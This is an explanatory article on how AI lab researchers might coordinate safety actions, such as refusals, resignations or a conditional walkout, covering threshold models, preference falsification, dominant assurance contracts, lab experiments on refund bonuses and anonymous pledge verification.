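# Conditional pledges and collective action among AI researchers on safety

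## Why researchers who share a worry often act alone

Collective action among AI researchers is when people who build AI systems work together to change what their employers do with the technology. Most of it concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers there have objected to the pace of capabilities work (making models more powerful, as distinct from safer) and to some customers, especially armed forces. They have written open letters, refused particular projects, threatened to resign together and tried to form unions. Some people have also proposed conditional pledges, which are promises to act that take effect only once enough colleagues have promised the same.

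Worry is common inside the labs. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem had a technical fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Mills quoted these people anonymously and described a debate rather than a joint refusal. Social scientists have long asked why people who share a worry don't act together, and most of their answers come from work on strikes, riots and revolutions.

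### What one objector can withhold

Most obviously, a researcher can withhold labour. A well-known researcher also lends the company a reputation that helps it recruit and reassure regulators, and can take that away by leaving. Employers also depend on staff to keep quiet about what they know of unreleased models.

A researcher who acts alone usually achieves little. If an engineer refuses a task, a manager gives it to someone else, and if the engineer resigns, the company hires a replacement. Even if the loss slowed the company down, its rivals would carry on. The objector gives up a salary, a say in decisions and access to the models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, points out that pay at these companies often rewards people for staying longer, and that some stay after they think they should leave. *Several promising software engineers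 have asked me*, an essay against taking such jobs, warns that a whistleblower generally gets only one chance, because the company will afterwards keep that person away from sensitive research. The sensible course is therefore to wait for unmistakable evidence, which may arrive too late.

A small example shows how these costs add up to inaction. Suppose that 100 researchers work on a project and that managers will drop it if 40 of them refuse to go on. Each researcher values that outcome at 10, in whatever unit, and refusing costs the person who does it 3. What one researcher gets depends on what the other 99 do:

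| The researcher's choice | 38 or fewer others refuse | Exactly 39 others refuse | 40 or more others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| Carries on | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If too few others refuse, a researcher who joins them makes a sacrifice that achieves nothing. If enough others refuse, a researcher who carries on gets the full 10 without losing the 3 that refusing takes away. This is free riding, which means benefiting from a joint action without contributing to it. Refusing leaves a researcher better off only if exactly 39 others refuse. Someone who puts the chance of that at *p* gains, on average, 10*p* − 3 by refusing, so *p* has to be above 30 per cent. In a group of 100, hardly anybody could believe the chance is that high. So they all carry on and get 0, although each would have got 7 if they had all refused. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain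 if enough people acted, but each does better by leaving it to others.

The table simplifies in two ways. It fixes the penalty for refusing at 3, but a manager can easily dismiss one objector and would struggle to dismiss forty, so the penalty should fall as more people refuse. It also assumes that everyone values stopping the project at 10. A researcher who thinks the project might kill everyone on Earth could value stopping it at 10,000, and a 0.03 per cent chance that their refusal would stop it would then be reason enough to refuse. Free riding therefore explains the inaction of mildly worried researchers better than that of very worried ones. Yet some very worried researchers also work at the labs, partly because they cannot tell how many colleagues agree with them.

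### Why people hide what they think

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tried to explain why revolutions surprise everyone and afterwards look inevitable. Kuran's answer is preference falsification, in which people publicly state a preference that differs from their private one. In the model, a person choosing a public position weighs reputation (the rewards and punishments for being known to hold it) against integrity (the discomfort of professing something one does not believe). The country's eventual outcome does not affect the choice, because no one person can change it.

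Let *x* be a person's private opposition to the government, from 0 for none to 1 for total, and let *S* be the share of people whom that person expects to oppose it publicly. The person sides with the opposition when

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Here *F* and *f* are the reputational rewards of standing with the opposition and with the government, and each grows with its side's support. *N* is the comfort of speaking close to one's real view. While *S* is small, only people with a very high *x* speak up. If some minor event makes the opposition look larger, people with a slightly lower *x* join, which makes it larger still. A regime that nearly everyone obeyed may then lose its support within weeks. Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini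 was telling close associates that the Shah would survive.

A laboratory can punish a dissenter far less severely than a police state can, but the incentives are similar. A researcher who speaks up in a meeting to call for an end to training risks losing the good opinion of colleagues, some of whom may privately agree. Silence among staff is therefore poor evidence that they are content. A weakness of the model is that it fits almost any history, because nobody can observe private views beforehand. It is consistent with both silence followed by revolt and continued silence.

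Some people decline to sign for reasons other than an employer's displeasure. In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, the organisers of a statement aimed at safety researchers, most of them outside the frontier labs, report that some declined to sign even though they agreed with it.

Even if everyone confided in a friend or two, that would not be enough. People who will act only if others do need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are researchers who would each resign if both of the others did. Ana and Ben have talked about it, and so have Ben and Chloe, but Ana and Chloe have not. Ben knows that all three are willing, but he also knows that Ana cannot be sure of Chloe and will therefore stay, so he stays too. A short conversation among all three would solve this by making their willingness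 common knowledge.

*Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) derives a rule from this reasoning, which goes back to a model by the game theorist Michael Chwe. A person is likely to take part only if they belong to a large enough group in which it is common knowledge that everyone would be willing to act if all acted together. On a network of acquaintances, such a group is a clique, a set of people who are all linked to one another. Large companies contain few big cliques, which is one reason dissenters publish signed letters. An anonymous press report is less effective. An OpenAI employee could learn from Mills's article that many colleagues were worried, but not which ones, or what any of them would do about it.

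### Granovetter's threshold model

The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model a decade before Kuran's that showed how much small differences between people can affect whether a group acts. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. A conditional pledge's threshold is instead a single number of signers that applies to everybody. Granovetter's running example is a riot, but he also lists strikes as an application, since being one of only a few strikers is risky. Teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers with it. By the same logic, a researcher whose right to live in the country depends on the job should have a higher threshold than a colleague with savings and citizenship.

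In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must act before they will. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but everyone else would join only after at least two others. The riot ends with one participant, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

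In general, if *r*(*t*) is the proportion who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is now the proportion of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the process stops at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd that point is 100 per cent. In the altered one it is 1 per cent. Granovetter drew the moral that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, and the two crowds are all but identical. The same caution applies to a laboratory where one person resigns in protest and nobody follows.

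Two people in the altered crowd now have a threshold of 2. Each is waiting for two others to act but sees only the window-breaker. If they agreed to act together, each would have the other as well as the window-breaker, both thresholds would be met, and the remaining 97 people would follow in turn. A conditional pledge is meant to let two people commit themselves at the same moment, so that the crowd can act without anyone's threshold changing.

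People in Granovetter's model can see who has acted, which is often harder for researchers. Resignations from a lab come months apart, often with no public reason, and a colleague may never learn that they were part of the same protest. The model also takes preferences as given, so it doesn't explain why some people have high thresholds, though many researchers at the AI labs can give an argument for theirs.

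### The case for staying, and what changes when a group leaves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, for Anthropic in November 2025 and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). Carlsmith saw a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future, and thought that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence with current knowledge. Carlsmith joined anyway, believing that a frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as testing safety methods on the strongest models and giving credible evidence of danger. Carlsmith also thought, without much confidence, that the world is better off on balance with Anthropic in it.

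One could object that the race between labs is a prisoner's dilemma, so each lab should follow the policy it wants all labs to follow, and stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors intend to "charge ahead regardless of what anyone else does", so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. This is a good reply to the demand that one company shut down alone. It is a much weaker reply to proposals for an arrangement that also binds competitors, a kind of restraint Carlsmith supports.

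Researchers most readily argue that they can influence a lab from inside, and *Several promising software engineers have asked me* criticises this argument more harshly than any other. To steer a lab, a newcomer would have to reach a position of influence without absorbing the company's outlook, push the whole organisation against its commercial incentives and then survive the backlash. According to the essay, many safety-minded people at OpenAI tried and left. This is a strong case against a junior engineer's hopes, but it applies less to somebody the chief executive already listens to. 80,000 Hours, which is friendlier to lab jobs in general, also advises against taking one mainly to change the company's culture.

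The other common argument is that a worried researcher who quit would be replaced by someone less worried. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum post, urges lab staff to quit. One commenter, who puts the chance that AI will kill us all above 50 per cent, replies that staff should stay until many lab workers can press their bosses for a pause, because their replacements would be almost as good at capabilities work and would care far less about the danger. This is a high personal threshold in Granovetter's sense, with a justification. 80,000 Hours finds the reasoning weak, because a company that offers someone a job presumably expects better work from that person than from the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that talent is scarce, so that an additional good researcher increases how much gets done.

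The replacement argument may hold for one person, but it does not carry over to a group. A lab can fill one vacancy from its list of applicants, but it cannot fill a hundred in the same month with people who know its unfinished systems. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) lists this scarcity as one source of AI workers' bargaining power. The post's author proposed a strike and then a union. The commenter thought that a strike now would only get people fired, but that one in a year or two might accomplish something.

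The argument from influence holds up better. If everyone who worries about safety leaves at once, the company carries on with the people who don't. A group's leverage therefore comes mostly from threatening to leave, and it loses that leverage once it leaves.

### Judging whether an action worked

Signatures and resignations are easy to count, and the count says little about success. Four questions get closer to it:

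1. Did a decision change?
2. Did the change last?
3. Would it have happened anyway?
4. Whose aims did it serve?

A cancelled contract or a postponed release is a decision, but a statement that management shares the staff's concerns is not, nor is a new committee on its own. It may take years to find out whether a change lasted, because a company can drop a project while reporters are watching and take up a similar one later.

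The third question, whether worried staff changed what their companies did, is the hardest to answer. Besides the employees' fears, Mills reported that OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and that Anthropic had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Worried staff may have brought about these changes, but lawyers, insurers, regulators or the executives' own judgement could equally have done so, and we can't tell which from the order of events.

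The fourth question is included because leaders can capture a collective action, meaning they steer or join it so that it serves their own aims. Agreement between staff and management does not prove capture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, but employees who called for such limits might have persuaded him, or have been right all along. Showing capture requires finding a point at which the two sides wanted different things and the staff's action served the leaders' purpose.

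An action can also backfire, leaving its participants further from their stated aim than if they had done nothing. A letter that everyone ignores fails without backfiring. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* describes one way an action could backfire. If a lab pauses its capabilities work and its best engineers leave in frustration, they take their skills and inside knowledge to labs that have not paused, and those labs speed up. People who resign in protest can do the same damage if they then do capabilities work for a less careful competitor.

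## How a pledge with a threshold works

A conditional pledge removes one reason for not acting, the fear of making a sacrifice that achieves nothing. Economists developed the theory of such pledges while studying public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. A slowdown at an AI lab is a public good for the researchers there who want one.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a river, where a lower dike is useless. Residents may stay at home because they fear that too few neighbours will help build it, which economists call the assurance problem, or because they hope to free ride on those who do. Tabarrok, who credits the distinction to the economist Amartya Sen, separates the two by imagining residents who would all refuse on principle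 to free ride but don't know this about each other. They would all help if they could count on the rest, but they can't, so they stay at home and the town floods.

The mayor can solve this version of the problem by asking volunteers to meet at the town hall and promising that work will start only if enough of them come. This is an assurance contract, an enforceable conditional pledge under which nobody owes anything unless the number of signers reaches the threshold. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter applies the same rule to money.

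### What a signer gains

Take again the 100 researchers whose managers will drop a project if 40 researchers refuse to work on it. Each researcher values that outcome at 10 and loses 3 by refusing. Suppose they can now sign a pledge to refuse, which takes effect once 40 have signed, and that signers keep their word.

| The researcher's choice | 38 or fewer others sign | Exactly 39 others sign | 40 or more others sign |
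|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Does not sign | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A researcher who signs a pledge that fails loses nothing, instead of the 3 they would lose by refusing without a pledge when too few others join in.

The general rule follows in a few steps. Let *T* be the threshold, *v* a signer's benefit if the action happens, *c* the cost of taking part and *k* the number of others who sign. With this researcher's signature, the action happens if *k* is at least *T* − 1, and the researcher gets *v* − *c*. Without it, the action happens only if *k* is at least *T*, and the researcher gets *v* at no cost. The average gain from signing is therefore

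(*v* − *c*) × P(*k* ≥ *T* − 1) − *v* × P(*k* ≥ *T*),

where P stands for the researcher's estimate of a probability. The benefit *v* appears in both terms, and it cancels except where exactly *T* − 1 others sign. That leaves

gain = *v* × P(*k* = *T* − 1) − *c* × P(*k* ≥ *T* − 1).

So a signature brings the benefit *v* only when it is decisive, but the signer loses *c* whenever the pledge takes effect. Signing is worthwhile if the chance that the signature was decisive, given that the pledge takes effect, is greater than *c*/*v*.

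For the 100 researchers, *c*/*v* is still 30 per cent, but that figure is now much easier to reach. A pessimist might see a 2 per cent chance that exactly 39 others will join and a 3 per cent chance that 40 or more will. On average, refusing without a pledge would leave this person worse off by 2.8, while signing the pledge would leave them better off by 0.05.

### Why the pledge can still fail

If everyone expects nobody else to sign, both probabilities in the formula are zero, so the gain is zero too. "Nobody signs" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no single person can improve on by choosing differently. Tabarrok adds that if signing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, pessimists do strictly better by staying away, which makes their pessimism correct. Signing a pledge against one's employer usually has a bigger downside, because a manager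 may see the list.

Optimism causes a different problem. Someone who is certain that *T* or more others will sign has no chance of being decisive and would be worse off by *c* if they signed. Researchers therefore have more reason to leave a pledge to colleagues when it looks popular.

Requiring everyone to sign would stop this. If *T* equals the size of the group, nobody can enjoy the result without signing, and the gain becomes (*v* − *c*) × P(everyone else signs). This is never negative for people who value the action at more than it costs them. But the requirement gives every member a veto. If each of 100 researchers is independently 99 per cent likely to sign, all of them sign 37 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, the figure is 0.6 per cent. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a forum post about financing a defence of the planet this way, opposed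 relying on unanimity because somebody who worshipped the asteroid would refuse to pay. At a frontier lab, some engineers would refuse to sign because they think the work should go faster.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, people contribute whatever sum they like, the project goes ahead if the total covers its cost, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that the equilibria are all efficient once one discards those that would not survive small mistakes and those that rely on a choice that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Staying out of a pledge that needs everyone is such a choice, provided that signing does the person no harm and they would rather everyone acted than no one did. The model also assumes that people know how much the others value the project. At a lab,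 though, signing may damage a career, and Kuran's work on preference falsification gives reasons to think that colleagues misjudge one another's views.

When people's valuations are private, the organiser has to guess where to set the threshold. Tabarrok modelled a sponsor who offers such contracts for profit and found that the best threshold is slightly above the number of people the sponsor expects to sign, since each signature is then most likely to affect whether the contract succeeds. If valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the threshold should be about half the group, and the contract succeeds about half the time. A forum post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that these contracts will rarely raise much money, because it is usually hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. The organisers of a labour pledge have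 less freedom to set the threshold than Tabarrok's sponsor, because they need enough signers to stop the work, however few colleagues they expect to join.

### Paying people when the pledge fails

Tabarrok's answer to pessimism was a bonus. A sponsor promises to pay each signer an amount *r* if the pledge misses its threshold, which turns the arrangement into a dominant assurance contract. The gain from signing is now

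*v* × P(*k* = *T* − 1) − *c* × P(*k* ≥ *T* − 1) + *r* × P(*k* < *T* − 1).

Suppose a researcher values the action at 100 and the burden of taking part at 20. The researcher estimates a 2 per cent chance that exactly *T* − 1 others will sign and a 10 per cent chance that at least *T* − 1 will. Without a bonus, the expected gain from signing is 100 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.10 = 0, so the researcher is indifferent between signing and not signing. A bonus of 5 raises the expected gain by 5 × 0.90, to 4.5.

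If signers receive a bonus when the pledge fails, "nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium, because anyone who expects failure gains by signing. Tabarrok's *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives an example in which a contract needs ten people to pay $80 each for something worth $100 to each of them, and pays each signer $5 if too few sign. A person gains $20 by signing if the others sign, and $5 if they don't. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. In theory the bonus can be tiny and the sponsor never pays it, because promising it ensures that everyone signs. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay a bank's depositors in full, which prevents the panic that would have made the promise expensive.

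This guarantee depends on two conditions, and a labour pledge could easily fail to meet either. The first is that the contract requires everyone to sign. If it requires fewer, Tabarrok's analysis predicts that exactly *T* people will sign and the rest will free ride, but not who will sign. The second is that the signers gain more from the action than they give up by taking it. If they gain less, *T* − 1 people sign, and they all collect the bonus because the contract is one signature short.

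The bonus also becomes less effective as a campaign gains support. In the worked example, all of the 4.5 gain comes from the expectation of failure. Suppose more people sign, and the researcher now sees a 50 per cent chance that at least *T* − 1 others will join but still only a 2 per cent chance of being decisive. The gain falls to 2 − 10 + 2.5, or −5.5. A bonus of this size can get a campaign started, but people still have a reason to free ride once success looks likely.

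### The laboratory experiments

Tabarrok has called the bonus a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who concluded in 1954 that no decentralised market could supply the right amount of a public good. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok summed up the laboratory tests with "and they work!" Cason and Zubrickas ran the first test, reported in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017). Participants mostly responded to the bonus as the theory predicted, and when they didn't, their choices fitted a model in which people usually but not always pick the better option.

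*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports a larger experiment, with 280 students at Purdue University in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth between 20 and 100 to each member. Participants knew only their own valuation, but they could watch the contributions come in. If the total fell short, they got their money back, and under some rules they also got a bonus proportional to what they had offered.

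| Bonus if the project missed its target | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| 20% of all contributions | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| 20% of contributions made in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Four versions with a fixed bonus funded between 48 and 63 per cent of projects. Without a bonus, projects that started slowly usually failed, and about a fifth of the group gave nothing to the projects that failed. When any contribution could earn the bonus, people waited until the final seconds to contribute and then sometimes misjudged how much the group still needed. Paying the bonus only to early contributors reduced this delay and cost the sponsor less.

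In a later experiment with 168 students, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, studied what people infer from a bonus. Each project needed funding from both of two investors, who could not be sure whether it was good. When entrepreneurs chose whether to offer a bonus, they offered one for 70 per cent of good projects and 31 per cent of bad ones. Investors then funded 46 per cent of good projects, compared with 17.5 per cent when the experimenters assigned bonuses at random. By offering a bonus, entrepreneurs showed that they expected to succeed. A bonus would be a less reliable signal for a pledge at a lab, since a wealthy sponsor who cared about AI safety might be happy to pay out on a failure for the publicity.

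The experiment closest to a signed pledge, described by Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), asked owners to say yes or no to selling an asset. The buyer needed several of them to agree, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. A researcher can likewise do better by leaving colleagues to do the refusing. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 per cent, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often as they did without it.

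These results are solid, but the sums were small. Participants in the 2021 experiment earned about $26 each, and every project was worth more to the group than it cost. The bonus made success more likely, but nowhere near as certain as the simplest theory predicts. Tabarrok said in a talk, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, that the sponsor has to pay in about a third of cases. Hardly anyone has used the mechanism outside the laboratory. Cason and colleagues mention a crowdfunding site and the private city of Próspera in Honduras. They suggest that most entrepreneurs have never heard of the mechanism, but allow that academics may be missing some practical obstacle.

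### From money to labour

A crowdfunding site can take a donor's money as soon as the project reaches its target. In the 2021 experiment, participants could not withdraw what they had offered, and Tabarrok's model likewise assumes an enforceable contract. But nobody can collect a researcher's future refusal to work the way a site collects money. When the fortieth researcher signs, all forty have to decide again, this time about actually refusing. They are again tempted to free ride and afraid of acting alone, which is the problem the pledge was meant to solve. A speaker at the Foresight Institute's seminar, who hoped to use conditional commitments to get a group of people to move to the same place, asked, "How do you verify people will actually do what they commit to?" The question also applies to a 2026 proposal for a conditional walkout at the AI labs.

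If the organisers need 40 people to refuse and expect a tenth of the signers to back out, they could set the threshold at 45. This works if people back out independently, but they probably won't. Signers will watch to see who is still at their desk on the agreed day, and each one who stays makes refusing riskier for the rest. Granovetter's model describes how such chain reactions spread through a crowd, and they can undo a joint action as easily as start one.

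Signers could also put down a deposit and lose it if they broke their word, but to hold them to the promise, the deposit would have to be about as large as what they would lose by keeping it. A researcher who would lose a year's salary by resigning would need to deposit roughly that much, which few would do. Alternatively, a trusted outsider might collect signed letters of resignation and deliver them all at once. That comes closer to holding the labour itself, but the employer could then offer people more money to come back.

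Conscience and reputation may work better than any of these devices. Tabarrok accepts that townspeople might help with the dike out of altruism or fear of their neighbours' disapproval. Cason and colleagues cite an analysis of a well-known experiment and 17 replications, which classed 62 per cent of participants as conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Colleagues who have signed in front of each other, and who will keep meeting in the same small profession, have stronger reasons to keep a promise than strangers in a laboratory. They are also more likely to keep a promise that requires less sacrifice, so a pledge to refuse one project is more believable than a pledge to resign.

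A bonus makes the problem of broken promises worse because it attracts people who expect the pledge to fail. This does little harm to the organiser when the pledge is for money. *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund*, a forum post, likens the bonus to a trap, since people who sign up only to collect it may have to pay if the project reaches its target. Their money is as useful as anyone else's. People who have pledged their labour can break the pledge by going to work as usual. For someone who never intends to refuse, *c* is zero, so signing earns the bonus if the pledge fails and loses nothing if it succeeds. The organisers would see the list of names growing but could not tell which signatories meant it. Those who did not would also have a reason to hope for failure and, as another commenter on the asteroid post warned, perhaps to sabotage the pledge.

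One small trial suggests that this happens. Arjun Panickssery, a blogger, offered to review a book if ten people each sent $20, and to return $25 to each person who paid if fewer than ten did. Nine people paid, and each made $5. Panickssery suspected that many had joined for the novelty or because they expected the offer to fail. Tabarrok's analysis also predicts nine out of ten when people value the thing at less than its price, though a single trial can't show that this was the reason.

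### Five hundred dollars to resign

A commenter on a forum about AI risk suggested using a dominant assurance contract to stop work at several major labs at once. If at least 90 per cent of the engineers at each lab signed by the end of 2024, all the signers would resign. If not, each signer would get $500. The commenter saw two possible reasons why the labs had not already stopped: most people there did not believe that everyone would be better off if all the labs shut down, or they believed it but could not coordinate. The contract was meant for the second case. For the labs' leaders, the commenter proposed an investment round on the same principle, in which organisations willing to sign would end up with more money if too few others did.

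Five hundred dollars is very little compared with the cost of resigning. Suppose an engineer sees no benefit in a shutdown and would lose $300,000 by leaving. If the promise were binding, signing for the bonus would pay only if the contract had less than about a 1 in 600 chance of taking effect. Since the promise is not binding, the engineer could sign however likely the contract was to take effect. For an engineer who badly wants a shutdown, $500 adds little to the benefit. In theory, a trivial bonus is enough to rule out the outcome in which nobody signs, but only if the signers trust one another to resign.

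The threshold of 90 per cent leaves little room for free riding, but it lets slightly more than a tenth of the engineers at any one lab block the whole plan. For comparison, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reproduced a count of the staff who signed a July 2026 letter in favour of being able to slow AI development. The signatories made up 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These are shares of all staff rather than of engineers, and well-known researchers signed at a higher rate, but the letter did not ask anybody to give up a job.

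A sponsor could therefore expect to pay. If as many people signed the contract as signed the letter (1,095), the bonuses would come to about $550,000. Even if the contract were open to all 26,259 employees in the count and narrowly failed, the bill could not exceed about $13 million. A large donor could afford that, which is part of the idea's appeal. But the sponsor would be relying on the signers to do something that would cost them billions of dollars in total pay if each gave up as much as the engineer in the example.

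The most damaging objection in the discussion was that engineers at each lab would have a reason not to sign. On this account, Meta's engineers had chosen to work there because they were not worried about safety, and would never sign. DeepMind's engineers thought their company more responsible than Meta and would feel it was wrong to quit and leave the field to it. OpenAI's engineers felt the same way about DeepMind and Meta, and Anthropic's about all three. A contract covering every lab would address the worry about leaving the field to a rival, because the rival's engineers would resign too. But it would certainly fail if Meta's engineers would not sign, and leaving Meta out would give the other engineers their original reason to stay. The account is guesswork about thousands of people's motives. If it is right, however, most engineers value the shutdown less than what they would give up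 for it, and a bonus cannot make them want it.

Even a failed contract might be useful. Tabarrok notes that the organiser learns exactly who wanted the public good enough to accept the terms, which could help in designing a second round. A list of engineers prepared to resign would be valuable to anyone planning a walkout, but their employers could also use it if it leaked. The $500 bonus would make the list longer but less informative, because some people would sign for the money. Without a bonus, the organisers would probably collect fewer names but could trust them more.

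## Proposals for a conditional walkout at the AI labs

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, sets out a newer plan in which researchers would stop work for a few months instead of resigning. They would pledge to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least *K* months, and the pledge would take effect once at least *N* employees at each frontier lab had signed. The post lists seven frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) and leaves *N* and *K* open. The idea came partly from a moratorium in synthetic biology. The proposer was not in a position to lead the project.

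As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has started a conditional walkout pledge at the AI labs, or surveyed lab staff on whether they would sign one. The year's largest joint action by lab staff was Pacing the Frontier, the July letter on being able to slow AI development. Its signers only urged the US government to back an international framework, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Google DeepMind staff who want a union have raised the possibility of refusing to work on the Gemini assistant, according to Fortune (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on 20 October, but it was aimed at the general public and had no threshold.

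### From survey to walkout

The plan would run as follows:

1. Organisers survey lab staff to learn whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them.
2. If enough people seem willing, the organisers open a secure website, where signers give their real names and prove where they work.
3. The site keeps the names secret but shows a running count for each lab, under a label such as "Org. A".
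4. When every lab has reached *N*, the site publishes the names.
5. The signers stop capabilities work for *K* months.

Signers could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or walk out against company policy. They could also come to work and do only safety research. That last option requires the least sacrifice from a signer and is the hardest to check. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and easier to sell, so the signer would have to decide whether that work counted as safety research.

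The survey could also help organisers set *N*. People feel safer in a large walkout, so more of them will sign if *N* is high. Suppose that at one lab 30 people would sign if *N* were 50, 220 if it were 200, and 400 if it were 500. Of these three thresholds, only 200 would be met. Organisers who chose 50 or 500 would fail, and might wrongly conclude that the staff were unwilling to act.

It also matters which employees count towards *N*. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub copy of that letter's public list of signatories made on 28 July, includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer alongside the researchers. A recruiter could honestly promise to stop advancing AI models and then carry on as before. If the pledge is meant to slow the work down, only researchers and engineers should count, so the site would have to check people's jobs as well as their employers.

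### What a low count would mean

The proposer expects the pledge to be useful even if it never takes effect. A rising number of pledges would show governments that many researchers were willing to give something up, which is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. If the number stayed low, that would show that researchers are reluctant to act, and therefore that governments can't leave the industry to regulate itself.

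The second claim is doubtful, because a company's spokesperson could cite the same low count as proof that staff are not worried. The count may be weak evidence of that, however. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that most staff are worried. A low count might be 99 per cent likely if most are not worried, and still 90 per cent likely if most are, since worried people may fear for their jobs, distrust the website or expect the pledge to fail. A low count should then lower the official's estimate only to 48 per cent, while a high count should raise it to 91 per cent.

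So a low count is very weak evidence that staff are content, but people will still quote it. It would be much harder to present as contentment if the preliminary survey had already found that most staff were worried and that many could not risk their visas.

A high count could also be misleading. If everybody assumes that xAI's staff will never reach *N*, people at the other labs can sign without expecting to give up anything, so their signatures show little more commitment than signatures on an open letter.

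### Proving where you work without telling your employer

Websites usually verify a job by sending a code to a work email address, but the employer runs the mail server and could look for messages from the pledge site. The proposer doubted that any way to authenticate a work address was risk-free, and had no real solution. Signers could instead show a badge or payslip to a trusted reviewer, but the reviewer would know who they were, and people can forge badges and payslips.

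Cryptography offers a partial answer. Many companies' mail servers digitally sign the messages they send. An employee who has a recent signed message, on any subject, could use it in a zero-knowledge proof, which proves one statement without revealing anything else. The proof would show that the company had sent a message to an address at its own domain, and the pledge site would not have to contact the company. The employee would still need to copy the message off the company's systems, and monitoring software might record that.

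The survey is easier to protect than the pledge because its organisers don't need names. One organisation could check badges and issue single-use codes that it could not later recognise, while another collected the answers. The proposer thought the survey would probably need approval from an institutional review board, the US ethics committee for research on human subjects. Getting it would mean finding a university or research institute willing to take part, and the board would want the anonymity problem solved first.

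### Information escrows

A pledge that withholds names until enough people have signed uses an information escrow, in which a trusted holder keeps statements secret until a set condition is met. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic analysed such escrows in *Information Escrows*, a 2012 law review article. One of their main cases was sexual harassment, where the first person to complain takes the greatest risk. Under an escrow, a victim can lodge a complaint that goes forward only if others complain about the same person.

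Callisto, a non-profit reporting system that began on American college campuses in 2015, applied this idea to reports of sexual assault. A student could record what had happened and ask for the college to receive the report only if somebody else named the same attacker. A later design required less trust in the people who ran it. In that design, each victim's record supplies one point on a straight line that belongs to the named attacker. Two points are enough to work out the line and with it the key to the records, but a single point reveals nothing useful because it could lie on any number of lines.

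Organisers of a walkout could use a separate curve for each lab, which can be reconstructed only from *N* points, and require all seven keys to unlock the names. A court order or a burglary would then reveal much less than if they kept an ordinary list. Disclosure alone can achieve much of Callisto's purpose, because two independent accounts of the same attacker support each other. But when a pledge site releases its names, the signers still have to stop work, and their employers now know who they are.

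Many would find that hard to accept. Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the Pacing the Frontier list, 267 were anonymous, although Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed under their own names. If nearly a quarter of signatories hid their names on a letter their bosses support, more would presumably want to do so on a pledge to stop work.

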